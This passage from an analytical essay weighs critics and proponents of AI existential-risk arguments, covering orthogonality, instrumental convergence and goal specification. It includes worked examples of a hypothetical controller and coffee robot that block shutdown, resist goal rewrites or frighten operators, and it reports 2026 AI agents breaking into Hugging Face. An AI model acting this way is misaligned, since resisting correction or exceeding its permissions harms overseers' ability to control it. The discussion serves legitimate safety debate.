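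Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) tried to separate out this effect, using 96 model versions with scores on all of the study's twelve tests. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. Adjusting for release date lowered this to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could be chance. Zhu also predicted scores on tests of paid professional work from the models' other scores. A single average accounted for 77% of the variation in those scores and three factors accounted for 81%, so the extra dimensions improved the prediction only slightly.

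The single factor may be getting weaker. On four tests, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, by which time models that reason at length before answering had arrived. The second group contained only four models, far too few to establish a decline.

The negative correlations in Krakauer's data can be explained without Kelly's trade-offs. After he removed the general factor from a set of five tests, seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, as if gains on one test came at the expense of another. Removing the general factor meant subtracting a nearly equally weighted average from the five scores, which makes the remainders add up to roughly zero. Even without any trade-offs, the correlations between those remainders would average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

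Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why a single number summarises models' test scores so well. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. Test scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker factor. On this factor, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at carrying out tasks on a computer and comparatively poor at vision and maths, as one would expect if Anthropic had spent mainly on improving computer tasks.

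The danger from an AI with the listed skills hardly depends on whether those skills improve together, because a company that pays separately for planning, persuasion and hacking still ends up with a machine that has all three. Whether they improve together matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. If they don't, an AI that became better at writing code would not thereby become better at deciding what to try next.

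Some gaps between skills have closed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. At its launch, according to R&D World, every leading AI system scored below 1%, although people could solve every game. By September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Within months of the launch, a critic could no longer cite these games as proof that machine intelligence is narrow.

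Judging research has been harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human expert was estimated to agree 77% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of a different model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The researchers may not always have preferred the better proposal. But deciding which research is worth doing is the job that never got faster in the right-hand column, and while AI remains weak at it, even perfect scores in mathematics and hacking may not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

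## Critics who did address the machine's goals

Cegłowski addressed the argument about goals in his 2016 talk, published on Idle Words. He set out six premises for Bostrom's case, named the orthogonality thesis and said why he rejected it. Others also disputed what goals a machine would have, some of them well before 2016 and with very mixed success.

### Complex minds and a lazy roommate

Cegłowski took the orthogonality thesis to mean that even very complex beings can have simple motivations, so a machine might discuss Shakespeare with you intelligently and still turn your body into paperclips. He disagreed, saying that "complex minds are likely to have complex motivations" and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He expected a paperclip maximizer to spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online.

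In MIRI's reply, Graves gave the example of a corporation that uses complicated planning and organisation to pursue a simple goal, maximising its net present value (roughly what its future profits are worth today). Graves also imagined a machine choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. If it ranks plans by how many paperclips it expects each to produce, it will build the factory, however good the case for poetry.

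This is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, which is only a claim about what is possible. But Cegłowski said "likely", and the fact that such a corporation could exist doesn't show what kind of machine people will probably build. Real companies also have messier goals than the one in the example. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, observed that organisations develop their own goals, which are never exactly aligned with their designers' intentions.

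Graves's stronger reply was that complex goals need not be humane. If the river controller also had the goals of keeping neat records and writing elegant reports, its motivations would be more complex, but the people downstream would still have no water. Complexity helps them only if supplying their water is one of the controller's goals. Cegłowski has a reasonable case against the paperclip story as a forecast, but Graves has the better argument about danger.

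Cegłowski argued that an intelligent machine might not bother to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy. His example was a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, and "all he did was lie around and play World of Warcraft". This is an attack on instrumental convergence. Graves praised the talk's account of Bostrom's argument but gave this as an example of a minor misstatement. Bostrom had claimed only that self-improvement is useful for many goals, so a single counterexample does not refute him.

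Graves agreed that people aren't maximizers, and took this as a sign that engineers might be able to build machines with limited ambitions. He thought this would take effort, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness" and because companies profit from systems that do more.

Laziness is harder to specify than it first looks. If the factory needs an output of only 50, the river controller can draw 25 units, which harms nobody. But suppose the pipe to the factory leaks an unknown share of the water, anywhere from nothing to three quarters, with every share equally likely. The controller's goal is to make it as likely as possible that output reaches 50.

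| Water drawn | Chance that output reaches 50 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 22% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 100% |

The controller draws all 100 units to meet a modest target. A designer could tell it to draw no more than it needs for a 50% chance of meeting the target, and it would then stop at 40, but the designer has to think of that. So Graves is right that limited ambition takes engineering, although the engineering isn't very hard in this case. He also assumed that people write the goal down as a formula. A machine that learned its habits from human examples might pick up some human moderation.

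Another of Cegłowski's objections helps the proponents. He doubted that people who can't build a secure webcam could program ethics into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Graves agreed that this was a good reason not to try, and preferred limited tasks and designs that tolerate mistakes. But if people are that bad at specifying things, the machine's goal very likely won't exactly match what they want, which is premise 2.

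Graves ended his reply by listing five beliefs and said that losing any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Cegłowski had attacked. Cegłowski was therefore criticizing the right target, since his opponent considered that premise essential.

### Kelly's plan to reprogram it

In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* (2014), Kelly called the problem an engineering one. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. If one did, people would change its algorithms. He knew that some people feared a machine would lock its makers out, but he couldn't see how being unalterable would help it.

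The river controller shows how an AI could benefit from protecting its goal. Suppose it plans ten days ahead, and after the first day its operators want to rewrite its goal so that it stops at 40 units. Output would fall from 100 a day to 63.2, a loss of about 331 over the remaining nine days. The controller judges the change by its current goal, so preventing it is worth up to 331 units of output. Kelly noticed something similar in people. He wrote that evolution seems to have made it hard for us to alter our own core mental code, and that AIs "may need the same self-protection".

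Kelly was right that people could reprogram every AI system that existed in 2014, and a machine with a reason to resist being reprogrammed may be unable to. His plan is good for weak machines and slow mistakes. But mistakes can also be fast. Knight Capital was able to change its trading code, but not quickly enough to prevent its losses.

### Is a machine that misreads its purpose too stupid to be dangerous?

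The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought the famous disaster stories contradict themselves. Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, published in 2016, summarised his view. He argued that if a machine knew its plan to destroy humanity came from a design fault and went ahead anyway, it would have been making similar errors all along, and so would be too stupid to be harmful.

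He had given the full argument two years earlier. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discussed a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to rewire everyone's brain. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that intelligent knows its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague and it has to cut its searches short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the rewiring plan is an error of this kind.
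3. In the story, the machine doesn't care and carries on.
4. It is therefore treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't.
5. A superintelligence would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account, which would make it safe.

The problem is in step 4. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to the paper, points out that a machine can accept that its beliefs may be wrong without doubting its goal. If the operators tell the river controller that drawing 100 units is a mistake, it can check whether some other amount would produce more output. No other amount would, so by the only standard it has, it made no mistake.

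Peter McIntyre of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told Gizmodo that a superintelligence "will know exactly what we meant for it to do" but could still be indifferent, much as people understand what mice want but keep them out of the house. People likewise know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have contradicted themselves.

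The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are also evidence against Loosemore's argument. They had a goal that their evaluators clearly didn't want them to have, but they were still coherent enough to carry out the break-in.

Loosemore had a better argument about design. The disaster stories assume a machine that calculates which action best serves an explicit goal, and nobody had built a general intelligence that worked like that. He preferred systems that balance many weak constraints at once, and he counted the roughly seven billion people alive as existing examples. This is a serious objection to premise 1, that people will build highly capable goal-pursuing machines of the dangerous kind. But McIntyre's colleague Stuart Armstrong said that there are many smart war criminals, which makes Loosemore's argument less convincing as a promise of safety.

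Brooks also doubted that such a clever machine could get its purpose so wrong. The *MIT Technology Review* version of his 2017 essay, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make*, lists AI with "values different from ours" among the things he said will not happen. In the original essay, Brooks discussed misaligned values under a separate heading and gave a full argument.

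Brooks accepted a mild version of the problem, a small-scale case of premise 2. After he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him advertisements for tickets to the same city, and he blamed "poorly designed evaluation functions". But he thought no program could be smart enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. McIntyre's reply also applies here, because the machine can understand the problems perfectly and still cause them. Brooks was, however, answering an unnamed proponent who had called a paperclip machine's decisions "just plain dumb".

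Brooks thought it was vain to hope for a mathematical proof that an AI shares our goals, since large teams working for years can't prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. This didn't alarm him, because people have lived with horses for thousands of years without, he wrote, "a single theorem about horses". But horses are only stronger than people, so the comparison doesn't cover an AI that could plan better than we can.

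His best argument, which had little to do with values, was that factories are extremely slow to change. Their control systems still imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, rearranging them takes consultants weeks, and one large manufacturer aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. A paperclip machine would have a hard time taking them over. This is a good objection to premise 5, that the machine could defeat people's attempts to correct it, as long as the machine needs factories. It is much weaker against a machine that does its damage through computer networks.

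### Pinker and the missing motive

Pinker (2015) accepted the orthogonality thesis and used it against the people who rely on it. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He argued that people want to dominate rivals because natural selection gave them that desire, and that a machine people designed needn't have it. He then asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards.

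Instrumental convergence is an answer to that question. Pinker got as far as premise 4, but his reply was about alpha males and testosterone, so he was arguing against a different premise.

By 2018 Steven Pinker was addressing the relevant argument, which concerns the machine's goals. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, describes an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker called such stories self-refuting. They assume that people are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant. He argued that interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence.

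Pinker's point about interpretation is the same as Loosemore's and has the same flaw. It is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's own claim in the same piece that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He said a designed machine could just as easily think like a shmoo, a comic-strip creature that happily barbecues itself for people to eat. If a machine's goals are that independent of its intelligence, it could just as easily be a paperclip maximizer.

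The point about testing is much stronger, since engineers do test things. Pinker had argued in 2015 that slow progress would leave "plenty of time for feedback" and for people with screwdrivers. A commenter on the online copy of Loosemore's paper gave the usual answer to this kind of objection, which is that the stories are only illustrations, and that people can guard against any particular failure but can't list them all in advance. Testing can also mislead, as it would with the river controller's first, weak pump. Pinker has the stronger argument if machines become powerful gradually and their early failures are visible.

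### The coffee robot

On 26 September 2019, Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. Their case was close to Pinker's. They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are very intelligent and mostly live alone, while female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. They argued that AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

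LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and this time commenters put the proponents' argument to him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. One commenter, Elliot Olds, said that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, and that he had never seen LeCun address this. Russell then described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person.

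If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button whenever p is above zero, even without hatred or a built-in survival instinct. Russell said this couldn't be addressed "because it's a simple mathematical observation".

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards into the objective. Both replies can be added to the same calculation. If q is the chance that retaliation stops the robot from getting the coffee, and c is a penalty for pressing the button, then pressing is now worth 1 − q − c. The robot therefore presses only if p is greater than q + c, which is impossible when c is 1.

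Russell was right about his robot, and the skeptics were right that people could build a different one. Zador then inadvertently supported Russell's argument by suggesting that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered in the thread that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty on the button wouldn't stop the robot from using a forcefield, so the designer has to cover every such option, including those nobody has thought of.

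LeCun understood the argument about machines' goals. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun, annoyed, wrote, "It's not that I don't understand it." He thought the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines but gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards", which he compared to building a car without brakes.

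LeCun also argued that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, which is true of one cup but not of a robot that makes coffee every morning. He said people could add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong, which was also Kelly's plan. He claimed that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence that this would hold for a fight between AIs. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who continued the discussion, took Russell to be worried that the defending machines would be armed and might have badly specified goals too.

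The best exchange was about Facebook, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which showed that people do correct bad objectives. Russell said this proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right, since Facebook did correct the objective, but only after the system had been running on it.

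By the end, LeCun thought they agreed that objectives have effects nobody predicts, so people must be able to update them. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system that had enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that people couldn't change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk.

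Russell didn't think every capable machine would resist correction, either. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* describes his alternative, a machine that is unsure what people want and treats their commands as evidence about it. If someone tries to switch the machine off, it takes this as evidence that it is doing something wrong and lets them. Russell admitted that nobody had a working system that could learn complicated preferences this way. But if his design works, premise 4 is false of machines built that way, and Kelly could reprogram them at any time.

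The blogger TurnTrout later complained that the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or one the machine will learn, given the world as it is and what people believe about the machine's likely goal. For the coffee robot, the question is how often p will be greater than q + c. Zador came closest to an answer in the thread when he guessed that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy. But his guess leaves out gentler ways to avoid being switched off, such as his forcefield.

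### Critics against premises

The table compares the critics' main arguments with the five premises: (1) people will build capable goal-pursuing machines, (2) the machines' goals won't quite match ours, (3) orthogonality, (4) instrumental convergence, and (5) a machine could defeat attempts to correct it. "Attacked" means the critic gave a reason to think the premise is false. "Touched" means the critic said something relevant to the premise, which includes accepting it.

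| Critic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle, 2014 | touched | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Loosemore, 2014 and 2016 | attacked | touched | attacked | attacked | ignored |
| Kelly, 2014 and 2017 | touched | touched | ignored | attacked | attacked |
| Brooks, 2014 and 2017 | attacked | touched | attacked | touched | attacked |
| Pinker, 2015 and 2018 | attacked | attacked | attacked | touched | attacked |
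| Floridi, 2015 and 2016 | attacked | ignored | ignored | ignored | touched |
| Walsh, 2016 | touched | ignored | ignored | ignored | touched |
| Lawrence, 2016 | touched | ignored | ignored | ignored | touched |
| Etzioni, 2016 | touched | ignored | ignored | ignored | touched |
| Cegłowski, 2016 | touched | touched | attacked | attacked | attacked |
| Chorost, 2016 | attacked | attacked | ignored | ignored | touched |
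| Chollet, 2017 | touched | ignored | ignored | ignored | attacked |
| LeCun and Zador, 2019 | touched | attacked | touched | attacked | attacked |

Premises 2 to 4 are about the machine's goals. Ten of these critics made their case in 2016 or 2017, and five of them (Floridi, Walsh, Lawrence, Etzioni and Chollet) attacked none of the three premises. The other five attacked at least one, although Kelly did so only in his 2014 essay. The proponents' complaint is therefore true of about half the critics it was aimed at.

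Even for that half, their objections may still have been relevant, because the argument needs all five premises, and Floridi and Chollet each attacked one of the other two.

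## The charge that the risk case changes its claims

Skeptics had a complaint to set against the charge that they attacked the wrong argument. They found the argument hard to pin down. That complaint can mean four things:

- A key word changes its meaning partway through the argument.
- The claims concern machines so powerful that no observation could refute them.
- Proponents make a bold claim, then defend a modest one when somebody objects.
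- The reasons for worry have changed over the years while the worry has stayed the same.

In 2016 and 2017 critics mostly complained about slippery words and untestable claims. Cegłowski never said outright that proponents shift their position under challenge. Brooks came closest to saying so when he complained about the people he debated. The plainest accusations that the reasons had changed came in 2018 and later, from people who supported work on AI safety.

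### One word, two meanings

Equivocation means using one word in two senses so that an invalid argument looks valid. Cegłowski complained in Idle Words that "general intelligence" shifts between senses such as skill at designing AI and an understanding of people. For example, someone might argue that an intelligent machine could redesign itself, that an intelligent machine could talk its guards into releasing it, and that a machine good at redesigning itself is therefore dangerous. This argument holds only if skill at designing AI brings skill with people.

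Cegłowski didn't point to a passage where Bostrom makes this mistake, and Graves, replying for MIRI, knew of none. Graves thought the argument would survive without the phrase "general intelligence" and tried to restate it. In this version, the abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators evolved for other purposes, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general. Those abilities also help with strategy and technology, and machines are easier to redesign and copy than brains. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute Bostrom, also replaced the vague term with something narrower, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires only the skills used to improve intelligence. Both sides could therefore do without the phrase, but they still had a real disagreement about whether a machine with those skills would have others too.

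The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a more precise accusation. They reduced the case for AI risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accepted both premises, but thought each was true of a different kind of intelligence. *General* intelligence covers everything human minds can do. *Instrumental* intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If "intelligence" has the same sense throughout, one premise becomes doubtful:

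| Sense of "intelligence" | AI escapes human control | Any intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful | True |
| General | True | Doubtful |

Müller and Cannon's example was a vastly improved AlphaGo. The real program is far better than people at winning Go but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about more than the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a machine capable of that should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon complained that proponents drew an arbitrary line, assuming the machine could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but couldn't recognise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

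Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His machine can have all of these thoughts. If asked whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal, it will consider the question and answer no, because it counts only fewer Go victories as bad. In the same way, a clever person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and conclude that it isn't.

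A paperclip maximizer can also consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Like the river controller, it would judge the change by its current goal and usually refuse. Häggström found an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and its paperclips unless it changes its goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would agree because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

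Häggström admitted that this reply leaves some issues unsettled if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals. Müller and Cannon had already brought their paper to LessWrong, a forum where many proponents write, in a post titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). One commenter who believes in moral facts saw no difficulty for the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine might know that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. Another pointed out that Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, all had general intelligence and pursued wildly different goals for years.

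I don't think the accusation of equivocation survives these replies.

A machine that can reflect on its goals may not end up with kind ones. But Häggström's defence works best for a machine with one clear goal. A machine with muddled goals, like a person's, might reason its way to different ones, which could be better or worse. Müller and Cannon also accepted that badly designed instrumental AI could do enormous damage, which is much of what worried Russell.

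The charge of equivocation is stronger for the word "can". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* examines a defence of the orthogonality thesis by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong seems to have meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but his wording more naturally suggests that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Someone who accepts the weaker claim but remembers it as the stronger one will conclude that most superintelligent machines would be hostile.

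Ben Garfinkel, lead author on the parody about supersized machines, explained why this doesn't follow in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With ten windows there are 1,024 combinations of open and shut, and only one has them all shut, but engineers choose that one. To predict a machine's goals, people need to know how engineers will build it, which they can't learn by counting possible goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper distinguished what is possible from what is likely, but readers could easily confuse the two.

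Skeptics can face the same accusation. Loosemore responded to the suggestion that he had redefined "superintelligence" to mean something too smart to make the mistakes in the disaster stories. He replied that distinguishing between two kinds of machine is legitimate if there are substantive grounds for it. That is a fair rule, and Bostrom can use it in his defense too.

### Machines with magical powers

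Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, borrowed Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not work out its limits. Newton might not guess that it needs recharging, and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI) were in the same position. He added, "We have no idea whether it can even exist," in a passage quoted by Wayne (2017) in *Machine Learning Is Like Money Laundering For Bias*. He said he would like it to exist, and that this hope had always motivated his work in robotics.

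Three months later, in his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky used a similar example for the opposite purpose. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner couldn't have recognised it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. Yudkowsky concluded that a large gap in knowledge or ability can give one side powers that the other can't foresee. He was answering Chollet's remark about "almost supernatural capabilities", but the example also bears on Brooks's argument.

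Yudkowsky is right that a claim can be true even if its audience can't follow the mechanism behind it. But the person in 1517 could still wait in the house until nightfall to test the claim that the box would cool it by then. A forecast can't be tested if it leaves out what will happen and when, as "a superintelligence could do anything" does.

MIRI had already rejected that version in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The reply denied that Bostrom had ever claimed a machine would be omnipotent. It argued that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees. So Brooks has a good complaint against anyone who answers each objection by making the machine more powerful, and he had evidently met such people, but the complaint is weaker against Bostrom.

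In his version of the charge, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) repeated the line without its last four words, which had become the most important ones. The next month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Incidents like that can test whether machines adopt harmful subgoals that nobody gave them, but not whether a superintelligence would defeat everyone, and nobody should want to run that experiment. Graves compared it with designing an aeroplane, where a full test could kill the pilot, so engineers depend more on theory.

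When people have to depend on theory, they can at least make it exact enough for others to find mistakes. Graves quoted Yudkowsky's advice to imagine unlimited computing power, so that ideas become simple enough to write on a whiteboard and for somebody to say "Wrong". Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes one result of this kind, by Nate Soares and colleagues, about how much value an AI should place on letting people shut it down. The river controller, which expects to produce another 900 units over its last nine days, shows the difficulty:

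- If a shutdown is worth 500 to the controller, it will try to block the button.
- If a shutdown is worth 2,000, it will try to frighten its operators into pressing the button.
- If a shutdown is worth exactly 900, it can afford to gamble. A scheme with an even chance of producing 1,200 or nothing is worth only 600 by itself. It is worth 1,050 if the controller can get itself shut down whenever the scheme fails.

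Anyone can check this arithmetic or look for a way around it, so the claim isn't immune to criticism. But the claim is about a machine that maximises a number, and a skeptic can accept every step of the argument and still doubt that anyone will build such a machine.

### From "will" to "might"

In 2015 Armstrong, unhappy with misleading articles that had quoted him, listed ten myths about AI risk. The first was that proponents are certain AI will doom us. He said proponents claimed only that the probability of doom "isn't low enough that we can ignore it". Loosemore answered with a passage from Omohundro's paper on AI drives, in which he could find no uncertainty. Omohundro wrote there that without special precautions an AI "will resist being turned off" and will try to break into other machines and copy itself.

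The quotation is accurate, but Armstrong and Omohundro are different people, and Omohundro says "will" only on the condition that no precautions are taken. If harm is certain without precautions, and there is an 80% chance that people take precautions that work, the overall chance of harm is 20%. The same person can therefore consistently say that a machine without precautions "will" cause harm and that AI "might" cause harm overall. Loosemore had noticed this condition, but objected that Omohundro then listed only dangers and didn't suggest how precautions were possible.

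Loosemore made a stronger case using Armstrong's own list. Armstrong wrote that it is very hard to be certain about a technology that doesn't exist, but further down he wrote that none of the simple solutions people had proposed "reduce the risk enough to relax". If nobody knows what the machine will be like, it is hard to know which solutions will fail.

The same difference between "will" and "might" came up in a response to Müller and Cannon. Their first premise is that a superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. A LessWrong commenter replied that nearly all proponents believe only that it *could* be, and that the more pessimistic ones think the chance is unacceptably high. The answer from the paper's side was that certainty was perhaps not required, "so the argument has a different shape". Here the critics had stated a stronger claim than most proponents held, so the weaker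 claim wasn't a retreat.

A modest claim about AI risk justifies action only if the risk is large enough. Cegłowski complained that AI alarmism multiplies enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. This is a serious objection to someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and relies on trillions of future lives to make it matter, but it has little force against someone who puts the risk at 10%. Armstrong's "not low enough to ignore" could describe either estimate, so a proponent who falls back on "might" should also give at least a rough number.

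### When the reasons change

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, called the alleged change in reasons "justification drift". He told effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that if their interest in AI stayed constant while their reasons for it changed, they should treat this as a warning sign, since it might reflect motivated reasoning. He still thought AI safety was a better area to work in than most.

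Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, gave a similar warning after a conference where people had surprisingly varied reasons for being there. He counted six arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others:

- A machine that maximises the wrong goal will seize control.
- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they wouldn't know how to make a machine try to do it.
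- AIs will quickly come to dominate the economy, and people will lose the ability to correct them.
- No human being is safe to trust with that much power, even with an obedient machine.
- People will misuse AI, or it will have disastrous faults.
- AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to steer.

In 2019, Adamczewski, who did his research at the Future of Humanity Institute, documented the biggest change. Bostrom's book had argued from a misaligned machine and a sudden jump in its abilities to the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the misaligned machine but dropped the sudden jump. In their version, AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually become less prominent. Christiano and Grace didn't seem to have a firm view on whether this would count as an existential risk, so they had weakened the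 conclusion as well as the argument. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguished "accumulative" risk from the "decisive" kind.

People other than Bostrom dropped the sudden jump from the risk case, and two comments on Adamczewski's summary suggest that individuals had changed their minds less than the field had. One commenter thought that people who worried mainly about misuse had surely existed in 2010 and had since joined the community. Another said that many people whose arguments relied on a sudden jump had always thought it less than 50% likely and were preparing for it in case it happened. They would have little to retract if it came to seem somewhat less likely.

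Someone who gives up an argument for AI risk should lower their estimate of the risk, unless they have found another argument that is worth about as much. Suppose a person sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from a sudden jump and, independently, a 10% chance from a gradual loss of control. The chance of at least one is 19%. If they stop believing in the sudden jump and have no new argument, their estimate should fall to 10%.

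In 2019 and 2020 the newer arguments were still underdeveloped. Adamczewski found that they generally had less detail than the ones they replaced. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many of them amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year, and that he wouldn't be comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending on that basis alone. He mostly disagreed with the more rigorous arguments, and those he was more sympathetic to were unfinished.

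Ngo also gave a reason, which he credited to Beth Barnes, not to make too much of the variety. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that someone would use it deliberately, that it would go off by accident, destabilise politics, or start a much larger chain reaction than expected. Cegłowski began his talk with the last worry, which was mistaken. In 1945 physicists correctly calculated that an atomic test would not set the atmosphere on fire. Someone who feared the bomb for that reason in 1944 and feared a nuclear war in 1946 would have changed their reasons completely, but would still have been right to worry.

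Yudkowsky's views have changed several times. In 2000 he founded the institute that became MIRI to build a safe advanced AI. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited him that year. Yudkowsky wanted Goertzel's company to consider stopping its work on AGI, and also showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing to create an AGI. The institute later stopped trying to build advanced AI and concentrated on making it safe, though Burden can't say exactly when. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

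In 2017 Yudkowsky also moved from "seed AI" to "capability gain", a term that covers any growth in a system's power from more resources or further improvement, with self-improvement as only one part. He announced the change, but it made his position harder to refute. Evidence that machines are slow to improve themselves would count against a seed AI but wouldn't rule out a capability gain, which might still come from bigger computers.

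### Knowing what people want

According to Burden, writers on AI risk before 2014 concentrated on how hard it is to specify goals accurately and to predict what a superintelligence would do with them. Garfinkel wasn't convinced that specifying goals is such a problem. Engineers can train a system to recognise faces or fly a helicopter without being able to specify either task precisely, so he wondered why human preferences should be so much harder. He also thought the paperclip story gets the order wrong. In the story, a machine becomes generally capable and then somebody gives it a goal, whereas in machine learning, feedback shapes a system's behaviour while its abilities grow.

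In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a stronger version of this charge against MIRI. He argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people, so specifying human values was easier than MIRI had led people to expect. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

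This reply predates GPT-4. In his 2015 list, Armstrong had already written that a powerful AI "will know what we meant to program it to do", and asked why it should care. But Barnett was arguing that a system which reliably recognises good outcomes gives engineers a usable statement of what people want, which they used to lack. He wasn't accusing MIRI of predicting that machines would fail to understand people. Engineers would still face the second problem on Ngo's list, making a machine that tries to bring those outcomes about. Proponents who had thought both problems were hard should worry somewhat less. Those who had always thought only the second was hard have no reason to worry less, but they should be able to show where they said so.

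### The 2025 book

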